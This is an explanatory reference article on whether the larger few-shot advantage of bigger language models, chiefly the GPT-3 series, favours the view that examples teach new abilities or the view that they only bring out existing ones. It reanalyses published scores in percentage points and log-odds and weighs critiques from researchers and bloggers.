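# Does the growing few-shot advantage of larger language models count against the elicitation view?

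## Few-shot prompting and the two readings of it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a stretch of writing, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers inside the program, from millions to many billions of them. A training procedure called pretraining repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the predictions come closer to what actually follows in a huge collection of text. A base model has had only pretraining, while an instruction-tuned model, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, has also been trained to follow requests.

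People use a trained language model by giving it a prompt, which is the text it has to continue. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that a very large base model could do a wide range of tasks when its prompt included a few solved examples. They also found that the examples often helped large models more than small ones, and researchers have disagreed since about why. The larger models may have gained a new ability to learn from examples, or the examples may have taught them nothing and they were only better at working out which of their existing abilities the prompt called for.

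### Zero, one or a few examples

Take the French word *fromage*, which means cheese, and a model that should translate it. There are three standard ways of asking:

- Zero-shot, with an instruction only: "Translate French to English. fromage ="
- One-shot, with one solved example: "Translate French to English. la mer = the sea. fromage ="
- Few-shot, with several: "Translate French to English. la mer = the sea. la fenêtre = the window. l'huître = the oyster. fromage ="

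The right continuation is "cheese" every time. The weights don't change, so whatever the model takes from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt does. Doing a task that the prompt specifies in this way is usually called in-context learning, though whether the model learns anything is an open question.

None of the solved examples shows what *fromage* means, so a model that answers correctly must have learned the word in pretraining. The pairs do show that French is on the left, that English should follow, and that the answer should be short. This helps a base model a good deal, because it has not been trained to follow instructions and simply continues the text. After a bare request to translate a word, another French word is a sensible continuation, as in a page of homework exercises. Even people sometimes need an example to understand a request. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*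 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, mentions a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't make clear what the table should contain or how to lay it out.

### GPT-3 as a test of scale

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, alongside seven smaller models with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All eight share one basic design and trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, about four fifths of it web pages and the rest books and English-language Wikipedia. Each can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time. All are base models with no extra training on the test tasks. Because the text and the design are the same, differences between the small and large models' scores come from size and the extra computation it brings.

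The largest step in the series, though, is from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 13.5, while each earlier step is a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8. On a chart, a gradual change within that gap would look the same as a sudden one. And because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment doesn't show how a small model would perform after training on far more.

Brown and colleagues scored all eight models zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot on more than two dozen published datasets and several tasks of their own. For the few-shot prompts, they drew examples at random from each task's training set, using as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Where they had spare questions to practise on, they tried several numbers of examples and kept the number that worked best, a small amount of tuning that isn't possible with a zero-shot prompt. Many of the scores are accuracies,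 the share of questions a model gets right. Translations get a BLEU score from 0 to 100, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. A model's few-shot advantage, or gap, is its few-shot score minus its zero-shot score on the same task.

In the paper's introduction, Brown and colleagues report that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size in all three settings, and that the gap between the settings "often grows with model capacity", "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better meta-learners. Meta-learning means learning to learn. A model builds up skills slowly during pretraining (the outer loop), then quickly adapts them to the task at hand as it works through a prompt (the inner loop). Elsewhere in the paper, they drop the hedge. In the caption of a chart that averages 42 benchmarks, they describe the faster rise of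 the few-shot scores as "demonstrating" that larger models are more proficient at in-context learning, though they warn in the main text against treating that average as a rigorous benchmark. The hedged sentence is the better guide, because the gap stayed flat or shrank on some tasks and its growth on the others may have other explanations.

The tendency also appeared in models after GPT-3. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of small models, found that putting five examples in the prompt improved results by 2.1% on average over giving none. Larger models tended to gain more, and some of the small ones did worse with examples. The models come from many developers who used different training text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size less cleanly than OpenAI's series does.

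### Bringing out or picking up

On the elicitation view, few-shot prompts bring out abilities that a model already has rather than teach it new ones. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) gives the clearest early statement of this view. In it, Reynolds and McDonell argue that the examples mostly serve for "task location", which means picking out the wanted task among those the model has already learned. They use translation as an example, since a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone the vocabulary and grammar of French. A stronger version of the view adds that smaller models also had the abilities but failed to show them. One can accept the first claim without the second. For example, GPT-3 may have learned to add in pretraining when a model a tenth of its size had not. Fifty solved sums in a prompt would then bring out an ability that the smaller model lacks.

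On the acquisition view, larger models gained an ability to learn from examples in the prompt that smaller models lacked. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had learned how to do common tasks such as summarising, whereas GPT-3 had learned how to learn new tasks. It suggests that a network can get by on memorised fragments when its training text is small or monotonous. With enough varied text, memorising every sum takes more room than a general method of adding, so training comes to favour the method. The text also contains countless small tasks that differ a little each time, and the most efficient way to predict them all may be a general procedure for picking up a task from its context. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was apparently too small to learn such a procedure, or had too little training. As of 2020 this explanation was a conjecture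 made to fit the scores, though it was specific enough to be tested.

Current textbooks often present both views. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way for models to learn to solve new problems and, in the next sentence, as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), examples activate the right part of a model's knowledge, yet in-context learning emerges only in sufficiently large models, originally at around 100 billion parameters. The OpenAI series does not support a threshold that high, since the model with 2.7 billion parameters already gained eleven points from examples on trivia questions.

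The two views disagree about what happened in 2020. Either the abilities of language models jumped, or they had been growing steadily all along and OpenAI's researchers found a way to use them. Brown and colleagues found that prediction error fell smoothly as training computation grew, staying close to the earlier trend. That fits steady growth but cannot prove it, because nobody can reliably infer what a model can do from its prediction error.

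The two readings also have different implications for testing small models. If examples mostly elicit abilities a model already has, a poor zero-shot score can hide an ability, and careful prompting of small models may give early warning of what large ones will do easily. If size brings a new way of learning, tests on small models give no such warning, however good the prompts. People were arguing about this within days of the GPT-3 paper. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 just a bigger GPT-2 and doubted that its few-shot scores marked a qualitative jump. A reader replied that the largest model suddenly did well on several tasks where the smaller ones had stalled.

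### From recognising a task to learning one

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. They explain in a footnote that they meant "meta-learning" and related terms to be neutral on this question. In their section on limitations, they describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the examples in the prompt are of exactly the same kind as examples in the training text. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a different format, or adapts to one particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They add that GPT-3's place on this spectrum may vary from task to task.

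Translation belongs near the recognising end. Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3 must have learned it in pretraining, though possibly from text quite unlike the test. They put made-up words and word scrambling near the other end. In one scrambling task, the model had to recover a word with a random space or punctuation mark inserted between its letters. GPT-3 managed this 8% of the time with no examples and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues reason that the model seems to learn such tasks from the prompt, because it cannot do them zero-shot and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, though they concede that they cannot be certain.

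The point about the training text has some support, since a search of that text for overlaps with the reversed words and anagrams found mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak". The zero-shot failure is weaker evidence. The prompts for all five scrambling tasks gave the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, but this is the wrong instruction for the punctuation task, where the letters are already in the right order. The examples may therefore have helped partly by describing the task correctly, which is the contribution the elicitation view allows them.

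The arithmetic results are harder to assign to either reading. GPT-3 did sums better with examples than without, from which Brown and colleagues conclude that adapting to the task, or at the very least recognising it, is important. nostalgebraist thought they were distinguishing knowing how to do a task from knowing that one is doing it now, and that the examples supplied only the second kind of knowledge. In that case fifty solved sums are far too many, since it is hard to see what the fiftieth could rule out that the first forty-nine had not. The scores partly support him. A single example raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 77% to nearly 100%, which looks like recognition. On four-digit addition, accuracy kept rising from 14% with one example to about 26% with fifty, when the nature of the task was presumably already clear. That could be learning, or a longer run of correct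 sums could make another correct sum a more likely continuation.

Later researchers have tried to divide the spectrum into parts they can test separately. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples show the model which task it faces, and it answers using what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of inputs and answers. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds an intermediate step, combining things already known, and proposes tests for a robot that puts objects in their places. The objects and the robot's movements stay the same across tests, and only the example's role changes. It may indicate the left or right bin, both familiar, convey a new combination of familiar constraints, or establish a rule matching sizes to slots, from a family of rules that the researchers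 kept out of training. OpenAI's researchers had earlier tried something narrower. Before training, they searched their text for passages that overlapped with the benchmarks' test questions and tried to remove them, but a bug left some in.

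## The argument from the growing gap, premise by premise

If small models get little from solved examples and large ones get a lot, the large ones can presumably do something with examples that the small ones can't, and learning from them is the obvious candidate. Written out in steps, the argument for the acquisition view runs:

1. The few-shot advantage grows with model size.
2. If examples only brought out abilities that a model already had, the advantage would be about the same at every size.
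3. So larger models gained something that smaller ones lacked.
4. What they gained is the ability to learn in context.

Brown and colleagues report the first step as a result and suggest the last, but they don't state premise 2. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of methods that adjust to their context, goes further. It describes in-context learning as an ability that appears only past a certain scale, and suggests that size brings "a fundamental shift in capability rather than a simple performance boost".

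### What each step needs

Premise 1 needs a scale on which gains at different levels of accuracy can be compared. Going from 10% to 20% and from 85% to 95% are both ten-point gains, but the first removes a ninth of the errors and the second removes two thirds. The premise also needs zero-shot prompts that are equally fair to models of every size, since a prompt that works for small models but not large ones would widen the gap by itself.

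In the comments under his 2020 post, nostalgebraist disputed how much scale had improved few-shot scores. He went through the GPT-3 paper's charts for individual tasks and found that on many of them, including at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests, the few-shot score had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters. On others it varied too much to show a trend. He granted that growth was clearer on some tasks, including translation. A commenter called dxu saw sudden gains in the same charts, listed eight tasks, and likened the gains to phase changes in physics. nostalgebraist looked again and saw noise. Neither reading settles premise 1, because both concern few-shot scores and the premise is about the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores. If both scores jump by the same amount at 175 billion parameters, the gap doesn't grow.

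The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which holds only if a model's size affects neither how much help it needs to find the right task nor how well it then does the task. Anyone who holds the elicitation view would deny this, and they have good reasons.

Step 3 barely depends on premise 2. If large models gain more points from the same examples, they differ from smaller models in some way. A defender of the elicitation view can accept this, as long as the difference might be that large models better understand which task the prompt specifies.

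Step 4 depends on what "learn in context" means. The same blogger, signing as nost (2021), pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the GPT-3 paper's footnote on "meta-learning" comes close to defining it as whatever makes extra examples help. On that definition, step 4 is true but only repeats premise 1. If learning in context means picking up new tasks from a prompt, step 4 is a substantial claim, and it needs evidence that this ability grew rather than something else that might have. People easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one. Looking back on his 2020 post, nostalgebraist still thought that the meta-learning label had caused "a lot of confusion".

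### Two questions inside one word

"Elicitation" conflates the question of whether few-shot examples teach a single model anything with the question of whether smaller models already had the abilities GPT-3 showed.

Suppose two pupils get a worksheet with an invented sign on it. The solved lines read "3 ¤ 4 = 12" and "5 ¤ 6 = 30", and the question is "7 ¤ 8". The older pupil knows her times tables, works out that the sign means "multiply", and writes 56. The younger pupil has only learned to add, so the solved lines don't help him. Without those lines, neither would have known what to do. The examples take the older pupil from no marks to full marks and leave the younger one at zero, but they taught her no arithmetic and only showed her which operation to use. They elicited an ability she already had, and they helped her more than him because he lacked that ability.

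The answers can also differ the other way round. If both pupils get a simple cipher that neither has seen, with enough solved lines to crack it, both may succeed. The examples then taught both of them something, but the ability to learn from examples did not come with age.

Reynolds and McDonell's argument for task location was about one model, GPT-3. They did not conclude that earlier models could have done the same with better prompts. On their account, GPT-3 had robustly learned, as earlier models had not, that text often repeats one operation with different contents. They also say that GPT-3 made it possible to give a task by demonstration. Their version of the elicitation view therefore includes a gain from size. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly combines elicitation with a gain from size, and the combination is consistent even if one disputes the paper's threshold.

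Some of the evidence in this dispute bears on only one of the questions. nostalgebraist noticed that on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but hardly improved with more. He took this as a sign that GPT-3 learned little over the course of the prompt. That is reasonable evidence about GPT-3 on those tests, though a model that learned everything it could from the first example would produce the same pattern. It isn't evidence about whether a smaller model had the same abilities.

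He also proposed a sharper test. GPT-3 might do sums because it learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, or because it can work out the rules of any formal system presented in a prompt. To tell these apart, one could give it made-up arithmetics in which the plus and minus signs have new meanings. A model with the general ability should do roughly as well on these as on real sums, and it should do worse when the made-up rules are complicated, however close they are to the real ones. nostalgebraist doubted that a language model had any such general ability, which he said would be "wild". Running this test on all eight model sizes, rather than on GPT-3 alone, would also address the question about size.

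### Three ways an ability can already be there

Whether small models "already had" an ability depends on what counts as having it. Researchers use at least three standards, often without saying which, and a model can meet one and fail another.

The loosest is that some better prompt would show the ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that most people in machine learning have something like this in mind. On what they call the orthodox analysis, a model can do something if there are some conditions, including the prompt, under which the model reliably does it. This standard is appealing because scores depend heavily on wording. In a comment under nost's 2021 draft, a blogger called janus reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description of the task, 50% with ten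 examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like documentation for Python code. Anyone who had tried only the plain description would have badly underrated the model.

This standard has trouble with prompts that supply the answers. If a prompt listed every two-digit sum, a model that could only copy would give the right answer every time. Harding and Sharadin use a smaller example, in which a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding anything. The problem is worse for the dispute about examples, because a few-shot prompt is also a prompt. If any prompt is allowed, then GPT-3 could already do whatever it manages with fifty examples, and the elicitation view is true by definition. The standard is informative only if the prompt may specify the task but not supply the method or the answers.

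Under a different standard, a model has an ability if a little further training would reveal it. nost argues that prompting underrates models because base models learn to predict how a text continues, mistakes included, rather than to get things right. Brief training on the task makes it clear what the tester wants, much as food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to show that it knows the way. His main evidence is BERT-Large, a text model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. After training on each task, it roughly matched GPT-3's few-shot scores on most of them.

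The difficulty is that training can create an ability as well as uncover one, and BERT-Large was usually given many more examples than GPT-3. In reply, nost says that training only the bias terms, a small subset of a model's weights, helps as much as training all of them. He takes this to mean that the training mostly turns up patterns the network could already recognise. That makes uncovering more plausible, but BERT also differs in design from the GPT-3 models, so its success shows that a small network can have these abilities, not that the smaller GPT-3 models had them.

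Experiments on in-context learning face the same difficulty. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models copy the answer of a nearby example or combine information across the whole prompt. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer and most of the rest preferred the one that fitted the rule. Training on synthetic documents that give definitions and then ask about them shifted models towards combining information. But the dispute is about the ability to use a prompt properly, and we can't tell from the shift alone whether the training created that ability or brought out one the models already had.

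The most generous standard counts an ability as present if it is represented inside the model, even when it does not reach the model's answers. Yang and colleagues followed models through training and found that they gave priority to the relevant parts of the prompt over conflicting examples long before their accuracy rose above chance, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change. In a simpler case, nost fed GPT-2 models of several sizes a list of American presidents with their dates in office and looked at the predictions for the start of each new name. The smaller models seldom gave the right name much probability, but it was often among their ten most likely guesses.

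It is hard to say how much of an ability these traces show. Attending to the right words is only part of solving a problem, since accuracy was still at chance. The result for presidents is also hard to interpret, because so many of them were called John, James or William. A model that knew only that a common English first name should come next would often have the right one in its top ten.

These standards matter most for the strong form of the elicitation view, which is that small models had the abilities too. nost came close to holding this view in a 2021 draft, which he published with a warning that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He thought that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities already evident in small models, making them more reliable and easier to reach. The one exception he knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic, which seemed to appear suddenly. Before publishing, he added a note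 that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden improvement at around 100 billion parameters on some tasks and smooth improvement on others.

### Why the gap can widen without any new learning

Premise 2 fails as it stands. Even if examples only show a model which task is wanted, a larger model might gain more from them for at least three reasons.

A larger model may know more tasks, so examples may help it more without teaching it those tasks. Likewise, in the case of the two pupils, the worksheet helps only the one who can already multiply, though she learns no arithmetic from it.

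A larger model may also do a task better once it has identified the task. janus noticed that when GPT-3 failed at zero-shot translation, it often produced a new line or another French phrase instead of a translation. An example that gets the model to translate raises its score by whatever the translation earns. Since a larger model translates better, the same example raises its score more.

Finally, a larger model may work out the task from fewer examples. Given the same ten examples, it may have identified the right task while a small model still gives weight to several. The acquisition side has a point here, because getting more out of each example is itself an ability, and it would have grown with size. Defenders of elicitation can reply that this is an ability to recognize what is being asked for, and that the skill used to answer came from pretraining. nost thinks that people who see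 a large model do better on a few-shot test tend to credit it with more skill at the task, when some of the improvement is in guessing which task the tester means. He adds that bigger models tend to improve at both together.

None of this means that the elicitation view predicts a growing gap. janus found that larger models also do better with a bare instruction, which leaves less room for examples to help. nost compares praising GPT-3 for its response to examples to praising a friend's hearing because she always catches what you say the second time. If larger models improve faster at finding tasks from instructions than from examples, the gap should shrink. Simple numerical models of task location can produce either a growing or a shrinking gap, so the growth of the gap is not much evidence for the elicitation view either.

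Premise 2 is much more plausible with added conditions. The few-shot advantage should stay about the same as models grow if examples only bring out existing abilities and size doesn't change which tasks a model can do, how well it can do them, or how easy they are to find. But then a growing gap shows only that at least one of these three things changed or that the examples taught the larger models something. Step 4 is the second of these claims, which needs separate evidence.

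### Tests that could separate the views

The most direct test is to improve the zero-shot prompt. If examples mainly show the model which task is wanted, a clear instruction should give much of the same benefit. The other tests change the examples. Arbitrary labels replace words such as "positive" and "negative" with words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model can learn which label goes with which kind of review only from the examples. Flipped labels put "negative" on every favourable review and "positive" on every unfavourable one. The examples then conflict with the model's semantic prior, its tendency to give the answer that the words' meanings suggest.

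Defenders of the elicitation view can reply that a model which already sorts reviews by sentiment needs only new names for the two categories, or that "give the opposite label" is itself a task that appears in ordinary text. Both replies have some merit, but the more tasks defenders add to those learned in pretraining, the less the view rules out. The table gives the view's predictions without these additions.

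| Test | Elicitation view | Its strong form | Acquisition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better zero-shot prompts | Most of the gap closes in large models | It closes at every size, and small models come much closer to large ones | A gap remains, and it still widens with size |
| Arbitrary labels | Accuracy falls towards chance | It falls at every size | Large models stay well above chance and small ones do not |
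| Flipped labels | Answers follow the meaning of the labels | They do so at every size | Large models follow the examples and small ones follow the meaning |

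## How much the few-shot advantage grew in GPT-3's results

The first premise of the argument is that the few-shot advantage grows with model size. Brown and colleagues published the data needed to check this in an appendix to their paper, which lists the scores of all eight models on 51 tasks with no examples, with one and with several. The appendix doesn't list the gaps between these scores, so the subtractions below, and everything calculated from them, are this reference's own.

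The premise that the few-shot advantage grows with model size holds for about half of the tasks when the advantage is measured in percentage points. GPT-3 gained more from examples than any of the seven smaller models did on 25 of the 51 tasks.

### The gap in percentage points

The table gives the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score for five tasks that cover most of the range. Differences are in points of accuracy or, for translation, BLEU. In symbol removal, one of the scrambling tasks, the model has to recover a word that has stray characters between its letters. In TriviaQA, it answers trivia questions from memory, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible ending for a passage.

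| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol removal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 26.4 | 58.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 40.1 | 23.1 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| French to English | 3.2 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 18.0 |

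On symbol removal, the few-shot advantage grows with each increase in model size, and it more than doubles between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. This is the kind of result that would support the acquisition view.

On two-digit addition, the few-shot advantage widens with model size and then narrows. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 15.4% without examples and 55.5% with them. GPT-3 scores 76.9% without examples and 100% with them, so it had only 23.1 points left to gain. The advantage also narrows on TriviaQA, but a ceiling can't explain that, because GPT-3's few-shot score is well below 100%. Between the 13-billion model and GPT-3, the zero-shot score rose from 41.8% to 64.3%, while the few-shot score rose less, from 57.5% to 71.2%.

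HellaSwag shows almost no few-shot advantage at any model size, although accuracy climbs from 34% to 79% across the series. This is probably because picking an ending is very close to what a base model already does, so there is nothing for examples to clarify. Whatever the reason, models can get much better at a task without benefiting any more from examples of it.

In translation from French, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores is largest in a fairly small model. With 1.3 billion parameters, the BLEU score rises from 3.1 to 31.1 when the prompt includes examples. GPT-3's score rises from 21.2 to 39.2, so it translates better but gains less from the examples. In all six translation directions that OpenAI tested, the gap peaks in a model smaller than GPT-3, at 1.3 billion parameters in four and 13 billion in two. nostalgebraist had conceded that scale clearly helped on translation.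 He was right about the few-shot scores, but the gap was smaller in GPT-3 than in some smaller models. Later researchers also showed that the zero-shot translation prompt was a poor one.

The growth is concentrated in the ten arithmetic tests and five word-scrambling tests that OpenAI's researchers invented. GPT-3 has the largest gap on 13 of these 15 tasks, but on only 12 of the other 36. Between the 6.7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3, the mean gap rose from 4.9 points to 24.8 on the invented tasks, and from 6.7 to 9.0 on the 26 other tasks scored by accuracy. So the arithmetic and word-scrambling tests account for much of the rise in the few-shot line on the paper's chart, which averages 42 benchmarks.

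That doesn't make the growth unreal, since learning from examples should be visible on unfamiliar tasks. But a reader who took the chart to describe language tasks in general would expect much more growth than there was.

### Why points mislead near 0% and 100%

Suppose each question has a difficulty, a model answers every question up to its ability level, and examples in the prompt raise that level slightly. If nearly all the questions are far too hard for the model, the examples correct few of its answers. They correct many if most questions are close to the model's level, and few if the model already answers nearly everything correctly. The few-shot advantage in points would then rise and fall as models grew, even though examples raised every model's ability by the same amount.

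Log-odds are a common way to allow for this. For an accuracy p, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The scale has no floor or ceiling, and equal steps up it multiply the odds by the same factor.

On symbol removal, GPT-3 recovers 8.26% of the words without examples, so its odds of a right answer are 0.0826/0.9174 = 0.090, or about one right answer for every eleven wrong. The logarithm of 0.090 is −2.41. With a hundred examples it recovers 67.2%, which gives odds of 0.672/0.328 = 2.05 and a logarithm of 0.72. The log-odds rise by 0.72 + 2.41, or about 3.1, which means the examples multiply the odds by about 23.

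The same calculation gives 3.4 for the 6.7-billion model, which goes from 0.42% to 11.0%, and 3.7 for the 13-billion model, which goes from 0.89% to 27.3%. From the 6.7-billion model to GPT-3, the gap grew more than fivefold in percentage points but did not grow in log-odds. If examples had multiplied GPT-3's odds by as much as they multiplied those of the 6.7-billion model, GPT-3 would have scored about 73% with them, slightly more than it did.

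| Task | Points: 6.7B | 13B | 175B | Log-odds: 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol removal | 10.6 | 26.4 | 58.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Natural Questions | 11.2 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 12.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 6.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.6 | 7.9 | 45.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, shows the same pattern as symbol removal over the whole series. The gap grows from 1.1 points in the smallest model to 15.3 in GPT-3, but in log-odds it stays between 0.8 and 1.2, starting at 1.0 and ending at 0.9.

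On three-digit subtraction, by contrast, the gap in log-odds still grows, from 2.0 at 13 billion parameters to 2.9 at 175 billion. The test has 2,000 problems, so the difference is too large to be chance. The figure for 6.7 billion is less reliable because it rests on 9 right answers without examples and 21 with them. On two-digit subtraction, the gap in log-odds doubles from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, though the gap in percentage points barely changes because GPT-3 reaches 98.9% with examples.

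The method breaks down on two-digit addition, where GPT-3 got all 2,000 sums right with examples, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, avoids this problem by adding half a success and half a failure to each count. With that correction, the log-odds gap grows from 1.9 at 13 billion parameters to 7.1 at 175 billion, although it shrinks in percentage points. If GPT-3 had got one sum wrong, the gap at 175 billion would have been 6.0, so the gap would still have grown, but by noticeably less.

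After the conversion, the few-shot advantage still grows in arithmetic, but not in several of the tasks where its growth looked largest in points. So the first premise still holds for some tasks, and whether it holds for others depends on the units.

### Log-odds are a choice too

The data can be analyzed without log-odds, but log-odds fit the assumption that questions have difficulties and models have strengths, which researchers often start from when they model test scores. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fits scores on a set of reasoning tasks to an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size, with a minimum score. That amounts to modelling the odds of success on single questions rather than the average score.

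Other scales give different answers. On symbol removal, the few-shot score is 26 times the zero-shot score for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 31 times for the 13-billion model and only 8 times for GPT-3, so by this ratio the advantage is smallest for the largest model. But the share of errors that the examples remove, calculated from the same six scores, rises with model size from 11% to 27% to 64%. Someone who wants to use the model for the task will care about that share, because GPT-3 with examples gets most words right and the smaller models don't. None of these scales is obviously better for finding out whether the examples do something new inside a larger model.

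Researchers had already debated this about single scores rather than gaps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extending the smaller models' scores would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in scores come from how people score the answers.

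Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a model's chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly as the model grows. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has five tokens and the chances are independent, the score is the per-token chance to the fifth power, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. They admit that the chances aren't independent, but the approximation matches the published curves well.

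They tested it on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored by exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each of the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, did better than chance. In a separate analysis of BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit.

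All of Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic prompts contained two examples, so their experiment can't show how much the examples helped. But exact-match scoring, which requires every token to be right, can also distort the gap between scores with and without examples. Suppose examples raise a model's chance of getting each token right by ten points, whatever its size, and an answer has five tokens. A small model that goes from 50% to 60% per token goes from 3% to 8% on whole answers, a gap of 5 points. A larger one that goes from 80% to 90% per token goes from 33% to 59%, a gap of 26 points. The larger model's gap is about five times as big, although the examples help both models equally on each token. In log-odds the gaps are 1.0 and 1.1, so the conversion removes most of the distortion in this case. Brown and colleagues scored both the sums and the scrambled words by exact match. BLEU has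 a similar flaw, since Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that it falls steeply with small increases in the error rate per token.

Two papers dispute the general claim. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting token changes rewards an answer for looking like the right one, which is little evidence that the model can reason. This objection has some force, since a sum that is wrong only in its first digit is still badly wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on multiple-choice exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still rose sharply once the model's prediction error in pretraining had dropped below a certain level.

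In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a study of very small models, the probability of the correct answer always improved well before accuracy did. When that probability was halfway through its improvement, accuracy was typically still between 0% and 15%, so the study used accuracy to determine when a model had acquired a task. Which measure matters depends on the question. If the question is whether larger models gain a new kind of learning, the gradual improvement in probability matters, because the acquisition view says that small models lack the ability, and a model that is slowly improving doesn't simply lack it.

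Schaeffer and colleagues say that they don't rule out emergent abilities, and the log-odds figures don't rule them out either. Something new may have happened between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters even though the gap in log-odds is flat. But because that gap is flat, the steep rise in points is no evidence that something did.

### Zero-shot scores that can't be right

Some of the zero-shot scores used to calculate the few-shot advantage are plainly faulty. The clearest case is WiC ("Word-in-Context"), one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Each question gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, but all eight models scored 0.00 without examples.

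A model that got all 638 questions wrong would have to identify the right answer every time and choose the other one, so neither bad luck nor ignorance can explain the score. Brown and colleagues report that they scored yes-or-no tasks by comparing the probabilities the model gave each option, so a model couldn't fail by writing something irrelevant. A fault in the scoring is the natural explanation. In *OPT* (2022), a report on models that Meta built to match GPT-3's sizes, Zhang, Roller and colleagues called the WiC numbers "questionable" and left the task out of their averages. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters, also scored by comparing the likelihoods of "yes" and "no", got 48.59% on the same task without examples, which is about what random guessing would get.

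With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 55.3% on the development set and 49.4% on the official test set. The examples raised its score from about 0%, far below what guessing would give, to roughly chance. Subtracting the zero-shot development score from the few-shot one gives a gain of 55 points.

This feeds into the SuperGLUE average, on which GPT-3 goes from 58.2 to 73.2, a gap of 15.0 points. WiC is one of eight tasks with equal weight, so it supplies 55.3/8 = 6.9 of them, nearly half. Take its share out at each size, and the remaining gap runs as follows:

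| | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE gap as published | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Without WiC's share | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

The gap still rises, from 3.4 to 8.1 points, though unevenly. WiC inflated it by a similar amount at every model size, between 6.2 and 6.9 points, so it exaggerated how much examples help far more than how much that help grew. This error is therefore not a good reason to dismiss premise 1.

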